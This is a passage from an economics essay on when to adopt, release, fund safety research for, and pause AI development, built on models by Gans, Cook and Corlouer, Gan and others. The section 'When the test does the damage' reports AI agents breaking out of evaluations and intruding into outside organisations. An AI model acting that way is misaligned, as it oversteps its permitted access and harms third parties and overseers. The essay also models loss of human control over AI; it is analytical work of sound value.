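In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. In one example, a company bears the square root of the social damage, so it counts damage of four times output as twice output. With growth of 2.6%, every sector then adopts after about 30 years instead of 43. A tax could slow adoption, but if companies in the most dangerous sectors bear the least damage, a uniform tax will not stop those companies from adopting first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous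 sectors until the chance of a disaster is low enough.

They assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. This makes waiting attractive, because a society that hasn't adopted the technology still finds out whether a disaster was coming, without suffering any of the damage.

### When only use reveals the harm

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) changes that assumption and finds that learning can be a reason to adopt AI sooner. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, people discover this in the first period with a probability equal to the share of the economy using it, so they learn nothing if nobody uses it.

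Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4. If society can learn nothing more about the risk, it should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. At a 30% chance, using AI everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But it also shows whether AI is harmful, so society can stop if it is and continue if it isn't, which is worth 0.7 on average in the second period. If society can reverse its decision, it should adopt AI everywhere at once, even though the expected damage in the first period exceeds the benefit.

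More generally, let $b$ now be the benefit per period, $d$ the damage and $\delta$ the weight on the second period. Full adoption at once is worthwhile when

$$\mu<\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}.$$

(A 2024 draft by Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus.)

The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period if both periods are weighted equally. "Lab tests" reveal half of all harmful technologies before the second period, whether or not anyone uses those technologies.

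| Chance that AI is harmful | No news | Lab tests, reversible | Lab tests, irreversible | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimistic society more cautious and a slightly pessimistic one bolder. Both should try AI in part of the economy, because using it provides information but leaves that part unable to escape any damage. Lab tests give no reason to hurry adoption in any of the cases considered, and they are a reason to wait when adoption is irreversible. This agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman.

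How much should be learned before release depends on the harm. Gans expects lab tests to work well where they resemble real use, as they often do for drugs and building materials. They are less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A school might find in a short trial that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the better personal tuition that develops later. Before release, a developer can test whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but can hardly learn how a million users will come to depend on it.

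The argument for hurrying also weakens as the possible damage grows. With damage of 1,000 instead of 4, and no learning from use, society should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 0.1%. Learning from use raises that limit to only 0.2%. If the benefits last for 50 later periods instead of one, the limit rises to about 5%, so a long future can justify more risk. But this still assumes that society can end the damage by withdrawing the technology, which may not be possible if the first accident could be permanent.

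Gans also finds that protection can reduce the value of learning from use, because society gains less from discovering a smaller harm early. When the chance of harm is 20% and adoption is reversible, learning is worth 0.6 if the damage is 4, but only 0.2 if protection has cut the damage to 2.

### Releasing in stages

In Gans's model, a trial in 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. Real trials can be far more informative. Suppose a product harms one user in 10,000, and the developer plans to release it to 100 million people. Releasing it to all of them at once would harm about 10,000. A trial with 50,000 users would harm about five and has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one case. If the developer expands from this trial to 5 million people and then to everyone, but withdraws the product after any stage that produces a case, the expected number of victims is about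 eight.

A small trial release can catch common harms because they produce small warnings. But if one user in 100 million triggers a catastrophe, a full release has a 63% chance of causing it and the trial has a 0.05% chance. A clean trial is therefore almost no evidence that the full release is safe. A small release is also uninformative if attackers wait for a larger one, or if the harm takes years to appear.

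Software engineers call a small first release a "canary deployment". *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes it as standard practice for software but finds little formal work on using it for machine-learning models when the world they were trained on is changing. A developer may then struggle to tell whether a new model is doing worse or its users have started asking harder questions. The new model may also have learned from the same distorted data that prompted the developer to replace the old one.

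A developer can also choose who gets the first release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game to model a release to defenders only, which keeps attackers one generation of AI behind while defenders prepare. In its case study of Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, an early release to defenders was the best choice at every cost examined. The best length for the defender-only period was 12 rounds under one setting and 24 under another. The advantage comes from the generation gap, so it would shrink if attackers obtained a comparable model elsewhere.

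Companies have their own reasons to release in stages. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can make a cheap, reversible change, called a "patch", or a more expensive and less reversible one, called a "pivot". The company's technical quality and reputation fluctuate. It patches when they fall to a lower limit, pivots when they reach an upper limit, and otherwise waits. Waiting has option value because each change has a fixed cost, as in Dixit and Pindyck's investment problems.

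The company also controls how often it publishes results about performance and safety. Buhai predicts that it will go quiet shortly before a major release and then publish a burst of information, and he proposes checking this against release notes and evaluation reports. If he is right, outsiders learn least just before the step hardest to reverse. His model maximises the company's value and leaves out harm to other people, so release stages that suit the company may be too few or too fast for society.

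### A limit on speed

Another difficulty for regulators is that a developer usually knows more than they do about what it is building. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) concludes that taxes cannot produce the best outcome because developers differ in their beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. It recommends that the regulator instead decide whether a new algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial first, and after a trial either approve a public release or withdraw the algorithm.

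*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines two kinds of learning that papers by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans study separately. People learn by scaling up a technology and by waiting at its current scale. Scaling up is irreversible, but waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects may appear only after long use at a large scale, so neither kind of learning can fully replace the other.

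A small example shows the regulator's problem. Suppose a technology can grow to a scale of 10. In each of two periods, it brings a gain of 1 per unit if it is safe and a net loss of 3 per unit if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 20%, and a report between the periods will reveal whether it is harmful. Growing to full scale at once has an expected total value of 4 over the two periods. Waiting for the report and growing only if the technology is safe has an expected value of 8, so society should wait. But a company that bears only half the loss expects to make 10 by growing at once and 8 by waiting.

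The regulator can solve this with an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the company itself, given what it knows. In the example, the cap is zero until the report arrives and then rises to 10 if the news is good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule in their model gives society a better guarantee than the cap in the worst case over what the company may know privately. If the company knows nothing extra, the cap works as well as having the regulator run the company, which is the best the regulator could do. If the company does know more, it may choose to grow more slowly than the cap allows. Society should welcome this, because the company bears less of the harm, so any news bad enough to stop the company is also bad enough for society to want it to stop.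 In the example without further news, the company would want to grow whenever the chance of harm is below 40%, while society should want growth only below 25%.

Between 25% and 40%, the company would keep growing when society would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this "weak optimism" and show that it can be dangerous under a simple tax on development. If harms are rare and extreme, each year without a disaster may leave the company just optimistic enough to continue, and society's expected loss can grow without limit. A fixed cap stops the company at a known level even if its optimism keeps growing.

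When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to replace with a better one. A company therefore gains nothing by growing or stopping early in the hope of changing the policy. The guarantee still holds when slower growth gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

But the worst case covers only the company's private information and preferences, not mistakes in the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator that underestimates the chance of harm will set the cap too high, and the proof doesn't help set it. The model assumes that losses are finite. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap on every developer, including any rival that hopes to release first.

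### When the test does the damage

All these models assume that testing before release is harmless, but in 2026 some developers' tests caused real intrusions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. In July the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

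Testing can therefore add to the risk before release. In the release model, suppose each week of testing has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 to someone outside the company. This raises the expected weekly cost of testing from 10 to 20, and the best testing time falls from 32 weeks to 18. Stopping early makes sense only if the danger comes from the tests themselves. A model that can break out of a test may do the same after release, in which case a shorter test only postpones the danger. The developer should be willing to pay up to 10 a week for containment that removes the danger during testing.

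The risk that a test will itself set off the danger matters more when the possible loss is larger. Suppose a company can buy full protection for 10 and has a 10% chance of facing a real danger. Learning for certain whether the danger is real is worth 9 to the company, however large the loss. If the test could set off a real danger, it is still worth running with a loss of 1,000 as long as the chance of setting it off is below about 9%. With a loss of a million, that chance must be below about 1 in 11,000. If the expected loss is infinite, the company should buy the protection before it runs the test, even if the test was meant to show whether it needed protection.

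## When should safety research be funded if the date of danger is unknown?

Developers usually know roughly when they hope to release a model, so they know how long they have to test it. A funder of AI safety research may not know whether the danger is five years away or fifty. The funder has to weigh the risk of paying now for research on systems that nobody ends up building against the risk of waiting until it is too late for the money to help.

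### What gains from an early start

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord set out five considerations that affect when people should work on existential risks (risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss). One, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong danger or the wrong part of it. Ord thought specific research done immediately could well be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

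The other four favour an early start. Course setting means working out what to do, which helps more before people have gone far in the wrong direction. Self-improvement, such as training or a better-run organisation, helps for as long as the improvement lasts. Growth means using today's work to get more work later. Ord estimated that invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another.

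If the date of danger is unknown, growing the money before spending it is worth less, and serial depth, the number of research steps that must be done in sequence, matters more. Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and money is useless once it does. Savings that earn 5% a year then gain nothing on average by waiting. Suppose also that a research programme has four steps of two years each, which no amount of money can shorten. Starting two years late means finishing in year 10 instead of year 8, and there is about a 6.5% chance that the danger arrives between those dates. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

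He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do more of the research on specific risks in the decades after that. In surveys at the time, the median expert estimate was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he meant ended in 2024, so even by his argument, effort should now be shifting towards research on specific risks.

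### Less time means fewer helpers

Ord later added a reason to do specific research early, which he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so each person's work counts for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modeled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* by comparing two problems. Roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years in problem $S$, and in the 50 years after that in problem $L$.

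The value of a little extra work on a problem is the chance that we will face the problem times how much the work raises the chance of solving it. Suppose we have no idea how hard the problem is, so the work needed is equally likely to be 10 to 100 researcher-years, 100 to 1,000, and so on up to 10 million. Each tenfold increase in work then adds 1/6 to the chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so each researcher-year is worth ten times as much, on average, in the first range. In general, the chance of success is linear in the logarithm of the total work $r$, and the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to $1/r$.

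Let $p$ be the chance of facing each problem and $n$ the relevance of today's work to it, which allows for nearsightedness. The value of work on early AI, relative to work on later AI, is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare early AI with later AI. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to later AI, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. By these estimates, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

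His second model reverses this result. It assumes that research attracts more researchers, who attract others, so that 1% more work today means 1% more work at every later date. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work raises the chance of success by the same amount whether the total is large or small. What matters is then how much work $h$ people have already done, because the same effort is a larger percentage of a smaller total:

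$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{h(L)}{h(S)}=0.22\times 3=0.66.$$

The assumption that work multiplies itself causes the reversal. It removes the tenfold advantage of working on a problem that will get little attention and puts a threefold advantage in its place. The second model also leaves out relevance, but that matters less, since keeping its factor of 1.5 would give 0.99.

Both figures are uncertain. Estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, so the first result could be anywhere from 0.46 to 9.9. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If success rose with the square root of effort, the factor of 10 would fall to 3.2 and the two problems would be about equally worth working on. He concludes that neither problem is orders of magnitude more valuable to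 work on than the other, and that there is a weak case for more work on early AI.

### A spending plan for an uncertain date

A funder can use these models to decide where the next unit of work should go, but also has to decide how much to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats this as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics for finding the best way to vary a choice over time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.

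A single funder has money $M$, which earns a return $r$. Each year the funder spends $x_R$ on research and $x_I$ on influence over the companies that build AI. With Cook and Corlouer's standard inputs,

$$\dot M=rM-x_R-x_I,\qquad \dot R=x_R^{\,0.3}-0.03R,$$

where $R$ is the stock of useful research. The exponent of 0.3 means that research suffers from haste. Spending 10 in each of two years produces 62% more research than spending 20 in one. The stock also loses 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date. A similar equation governs influence, which fades faster, by half in under three years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

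The two stocks together determine how prepared people are, and the funder maximises

$$U=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that AGI arrives at time $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the chance that it goes well given the preparation done by then. The last factor accounts for other disasters that would make the work useless, which occur at a rate $d$ of 2% a year. Along the best path, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar saved all add the same amount to $U$.

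The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. At a 4% chance of success, a little more preparation adds only about a sixth of what it adds at 50%. A funder near the bottom of the curve may therefore do better to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part.

The table gives the share of capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030. An "easy" problem has a 25% chance of success if AGI arrives immediately, a "medium" one 10% and a "hard" one 4%.

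| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near, because saved money will probably never be useful, and the slowest if AGI is decades away, because the money can grow until it is enough to make a difference.

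Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that this was too little. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best plan raises $U$ by 39% over spending a constant 4% a year if the median date is 2030, and by 12% if it is 2050. For a hard problem with a median date of 2050, the gain is under 2%.

They also considered a late warning that tells the funder exactly when AGI will arrive. Six months' notice, with 10% of the money spent in that time, raises $U$ by 36%. A year's notice, with 20% of the money spent, raises it by 56%. The prospect of such a warning means the funder should spend more beforehand, whereas in the standing case expecting news is a reason to delay spending.

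Cook and Corlouer assume that in the final months, doubling the budget increases the rate of progress by only about 3.5%, while doubling the stock of earlier research increases it by 23%. A warning is therefore most useful to people who have already done much of the work, and a funder who saves all their money until one arrives will have trouble spending it well.

The 35% figure deserves less weight than the 5%. Cook chose the model's inputs, of which there are about 40, and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each but sometimes no more. In November 2022 he added a simulation that treated nearly all of them as uncertain. In that simulation, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but a plan that has to do reasonably well in many possible worlds evidently spends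 less than one designed for an early and difficult problem.

### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's dates come from 2022, when the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a prediction website, was 2040, 18 years away. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report a Metaculus median of 2032 as of April 2026, six years away, though other forecasts they list range from 2027 to 2047. The table's first column, where the median was eight years away, is now the closest match for someone who accepts the Metaculus forecast.

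The same change affects Cotton-Barratt's comparison. He defined "soon" as up to 2035, so anyone with a median of 2032 thinks early AI is more likely than later AI. If we raise the first ratio from 0.22 to just 1 and leave the others alone, his first model favours work on early AI by 15 to 1 and his second by 3 to 1. The second originally favoured work on later AI. The other ratios have surely changed as well.

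The funding assumption is harder to update. Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion for AI safety, based on total wealth of about $32 billion among donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt a few weeks after the article appeared. In their model, halving the starting money lowers $U$ from 0.32 to 0.22. They also expected the money to grow by 20% a year at first. Without that growth, the best rate of spending falls, which is the opposite of the effect of the earlier dates.

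Growiec and Prettner rely on old figures for safety spending, such as about $50 million on catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Cook and Corlouer's model includes only research that its funder pays for, which they consider its biggest weakness. Research that AI companies pay for themselves makes a philanthropist's spending schedule less important. The model's funder also cannot delay AGI, so the model excludes pausing development to allow more time for research.

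### How large a budget can a danger justify?

A spending rate of 5% or 35% depends on how much money a funder has. To ask how much society should spend, we can start with a result from information security. In 2002, a year before their wait-and-see argument, Gordon and Loeb found that, under two broad assumptions about how protection works, a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on protection.

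The simplest case shows where the number comes from. Suppose the expected loss is $E$ and spending $z$ reduces it to $Ee^{-kz}$. The total cost, $Ee^{-kz}+z$, is lowest at

$$z=\frac{\ln(kE)}{k}.$$

As a share of the expected loss, this is $\ln(kE)/(kE)$, which never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%. The limit depends on returns diminishing in this way. For example, if a company can eliminate an expected loss of 100 by spending 90, it should spend the 90.

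We can apply this to the standing case, with Pareto losses and a minimum loss of 500. The danger again has a 10% chance of being real, but each unit of spending now cuts the remaining expected loss by about 5%.

| Losses | Expected loss | Best spending | Gordon-Loeb ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index 2 | 100 | 32 | 37 |
| Tail index 1, capped at 1 million | 430 | 61 | 158 |
| Tail index 1, capped at 1 billion | 775 | 73 | 285 |
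| Tail index 1, no cap | infinite | no finite amount | none |

If the expected loss is infinite, a ceiling of 37% of it is no limit. Any finite amount of this protection also leaves the expected loss infinite, so the calculation sets no stopping point for spending. If the loss is capped, the best spending rises far more slowly than the ceiling because it depends on the logarithm of the loss. The ceiling can therefore show that a budget is too large, but a budget below it is not necessarily right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) includes a section that applies Gordon and Loeb's model to controls on what AI agents may do.

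*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a similar curve for the whole economy. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years if the spending removed the whole risk.

Jones's model allows for spending that works only partly. In the baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Research can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When he draws the inputs at random from wide ranges, the optimal spending averages above 8%. Spending nothing is best if the risk is low and research does little to reduce it. He counts only people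 alive today, and giving weight to future generations would raise the figures.

These percentages look too high for the model's assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one. If we count all ten years, the best level of spending is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%, and it rises to 1% of GDP a year at a risk of about 2.6%. The best level is then 8.3% at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Those two risks are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers, so a large budget still makes sense for someone who believes them, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

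Growiec and Prettner ask how much consumption society should give up to remove the risk entirely. With logarithmic utility, a 3% discount rate and AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year, society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that rate of growth, consumption rises eightfold in seven years, so over the long run the sacrifice is like a seven-year delay. If growth and the discount rate are both 5%, the sacrifice falls to 69%. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, society should give up 25% under the first assumptions and 12% under the second.

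They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research. Their figures alone don't establish this, because even if removing all the risk is worth a high price, the next billion dollars might remove very little of it. If nobody knows how to reduce the danger, the best budget may be small even when the stakes are enormous. Jones's model includes the effectiveness of spending, but nobody has measured it.

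Attitudes to risk matter even more in their related question of how much danger society should accept in exchange for 30% growth. Society should accept a 45% risk with logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% if relative risk aversion is 1.5. Their results imply that the second figure also assumes people today consume about 47,000 times as much as the level at which life would be no better than death. If the ratio were 100 instead, society should accept a risk of about 6%.

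*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not consider its incentives to help or harm them. If such a system had reasons to cooperate, the danger would be smaller, and so would the right budget for safety research.

### What if the work is aimed at the wrong systems?

Early research may turn out to be about the wrong kind of AI. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI does not arrive until 2050, only 1% to 30% of the research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful. That is a loss of about 4% to 15% a year over 28 years, compared with the 3% they assume in their model for safety research as a whole. Ord adds that someone else might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it easier.

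How much this loss matters depends on when the danger comes. At the same rates, between 37% and 77% of research done in 2026 would still be useful in 2032. Research on current systems is most relevant if danger comes soon, when nobody would have time to start again. The objection is therefore much stronger against research intended for 2050.

In Cotton-Barratt's first model, scarcity can make up for low relevance. If a piece of work is only a tenth as relevant as it might be, but the problem will receive only a tenth as much work in total, the two effects cancel. A funder can therefore still have good reason to pay for early research, even if they expect most of it to turn out irrelevant.

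Ord also makes exceptions to his advice. Some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. Early research can also attract academics to a new field and give a movement concrete results, without which it will struggle to keep its supporters. In each case the research is worth doing even if its results later go out of date.

A funder can also invest in resources that are useful whatever kind of AI arrives. Ord points out that money, skills and political influence can all go to whichever problem proves most important. If the technology changes, a fellowship that trains researchers keeps more of its value than a project on one model's flaws. But training takes years to produce results, so it is less useful to a funder who expects danger soon. Cotton-Barratt suggests separate projects for early and late AI instead of one project that compromises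 between them.

He also notes that people hate looking silly. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, anyone who prepares for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted years of work. Funders who judge research by whether the danger arrived when the research assumed it might will therefore support too little of it.

A newer version of the objection is that AI will soon do safety research better and more cheaply than people can. Growiec and Prettner describe this as the industry's main strategy, in which each generation of automated researchers helps to align the next. If it works, funders could have gotten much of today's research for less money by waiting a little. But developers first need a way to check the automated researchers' results, and they cannot safely leave that problem to the same systems.

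## When should AI development pause for safety research?

Safety research needs time as well as money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slower progress in AI capabilities could give safety researchers another year or two. Whether the extra time makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how much researchers learn and how dangerous existing models are in the meantime.

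### What a month's pause is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one leading developer moving between two milestones. At the first, AI can do all of the developer's software engineering. At the second, it outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the developer needs 18 months to move between them. Its computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. It uses 50% of its compute for research into more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

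The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. If $F$ is the capability of the best model, $\dot F$ is the speed at which it rises, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard per month is

$$\lambda=\big[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}.$$

The *state hazard*, $h(F)$, is the danger of having a model of capability $F$, and it builds up while the developer keeps the model running. The *step hazard*, $k(F)$, is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, and its total depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion, for the current model and every later one. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share cuts all later hazard by 8.3%.

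Suppose the developer pauses at time $t$ and afterwards follows the path it would have followed anyway. Let $A(t)$ be the hazard still ahead, added up over the rest of the path, and let $w(t)=h(F)e^{-S}$ be the hazard of standing still. If researchers add $m$ to safety knowledge each month, a short pause of length $\delta$ reduces the hazard ahead by about $m\delta A(t)$. It also exposes people to the current model for longer, which adds about $w(t)\delta$. The net saving per month is therefore

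$$mA(t)-w(t).$$

A total hazard of $H$ gives a probability of catastrophe of $1-e^{-H}$, so the 75% risk that Gan assumes at full speed corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. The table uses his formulas at the usual safety share, where $m$ is 0.086.

| Month when the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month's research | Added by a month's wait | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
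| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A pause that starts after month 15.9 adds more danger than it prevents, because a very dangerous model keeps running during the pause and little danger remains afterward for new knowledge to reduce. People might be most eager to pause in the last three months, when capability rises fastest and three quarters of the danger occurs.

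During a longer pause, the new knowledge also makes the waiting itself safer. The total saving from a pause of $\delta$ months is

$$\frac{1-e^{-m\delta}}{m}\,\big[mA(t)-w(t)\big].$$

A 12-month pause at the start has a total benefit of about 7.5 times the first month's rate. It lowers the total hazard from 1.386 to 0.511 and the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan assumed the 40% figure. The AI Futures Project had judged that a system of risk limits would cut the risk to about 40%, and Gan treated that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match.

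How the developer uses its compute during the pause matters as much as the pause's length. If it moves the compute from capability research to safety research, the safety share rises from 5% to 55%. Because of diminishing returns, researchers then learn only 2.16 times as fast, but a 12-month pause still cuts the risk to 15%. By the same formula, a 24-month pause at the usual 5% share would cut it to 18%. If the developer uses all its compute to serve customers during a 12-month pause, the risk falls only to about 57%.

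A developer can also do more safety research without pausing. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers taking the extra compute from customers, mainly in the early months. This cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any milestone, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

All these figures follow from the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the 40%. Gan presents the figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The group's forecasts for the time between the two milestones have medians of 9 to 18 months, but one gives a 10% chance of more than 3.6 years and another gives a 10% chance of more than 15.5 years. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

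The timing depends less on the 75% estimate of full-speed risk than on the other judgments. For someone who estimates 10% instead, every hazard in the model is about 8% as large. The 12-month pause with extra safety research then cuts the risk from 10% to about 1.2%, and a pause stops being worthwhile in the same month as before.

### When a later pause is better

In the basic scenario, an earlier pause is better because what researchers learn from it protects more of the development that follows. But researchers may learn more from stronger models, and what they learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which compute for capability research goes to safety research instead.

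| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives from start to end | Best month to start | Points of risk saved by starting at once | Points saved by starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 3 times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 3 times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

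Waiting clearly helps only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it saves about three more percentage points of risk. In the basic scenario, a developer that waits until month 9.2 would face a risk of about 24% instead of 15%. Someone who gives the first and last rows equal odds should therefore pause at once. This advice depends on how long development takes. If the full-speed path lasts 36 months, the gain from waiting in the last row rises to about six points, and the best time to start the pause is month 26.

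A pause can reduce the risk slightly even if nobody learns anything during it, because the developer's compute keeps growing. After a 12-month pause at the start, the developer moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each, which lowers the risk by 4.7 points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the risk of staying at the current level outweighs this gain.

Slowing down raises the risk when safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's examples, a rule limits capability research to 7.7% of compute, so the developer finishes in month 30 instead of month 18. The developer spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones, and the risk rises by 5.4 points. When safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a rule of this kind lowers the risk by more than 58 points, so its value depends almost entirely on what researchers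 learn.

The benefit of catching up after a pause depends on fast advances being no more dangerous than slow ones. If a sudden jump gives people less time to notice problems, the unused compute that accumulates during a pause, which critics of pauses often call an "overhang", could make the next stage riskier.

### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

A regulator may want to promise the public that the hazard will never exceed some ceiling, and promise the developer that no milestone will be delayed by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan asks when both promises are possible. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit changes as the regulator learns, but Gan assumes the regulator must commit before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

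In the scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, at which rate a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. Research therefore has to reduce that hazard 57-fold. Even with all its compute in safety research, the developer adds at most 0.236 to $S$ each month, so it needs at least

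$$\frac{\ln 57}{0.236}\approx 17.2\text{ months}.$$

The 18 months of full-speed development and the permitted year of delay total 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no plan can meet the limits on both danger and delay, so the regulator would have to relax at least one of them.

This minimum is optimistic because it sets aside no compute for building the final model. Gan also describes a plan that works in practice if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The developer puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original schedule a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can do the same capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the rest for safety. Gan doesn't prove whether any plan works if safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive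 as he assumes.

At 69%, the plan leaves a catastrophe risk of 8%. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, the developer can keep both promises with an initial pause of 7.5 months, and customers lose only 4.1% of that value. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable even if it doesn't help estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

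A ceiling on the monthly hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. A ceiling can even raise the total risk. In a version where safety research is only a quarter as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75%, slowing down to stay under the ceiling adds 52 months. The developer faces less danger each month, but the longer exposure raises the total risk to 95%.

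### Counting the deaths during a delay

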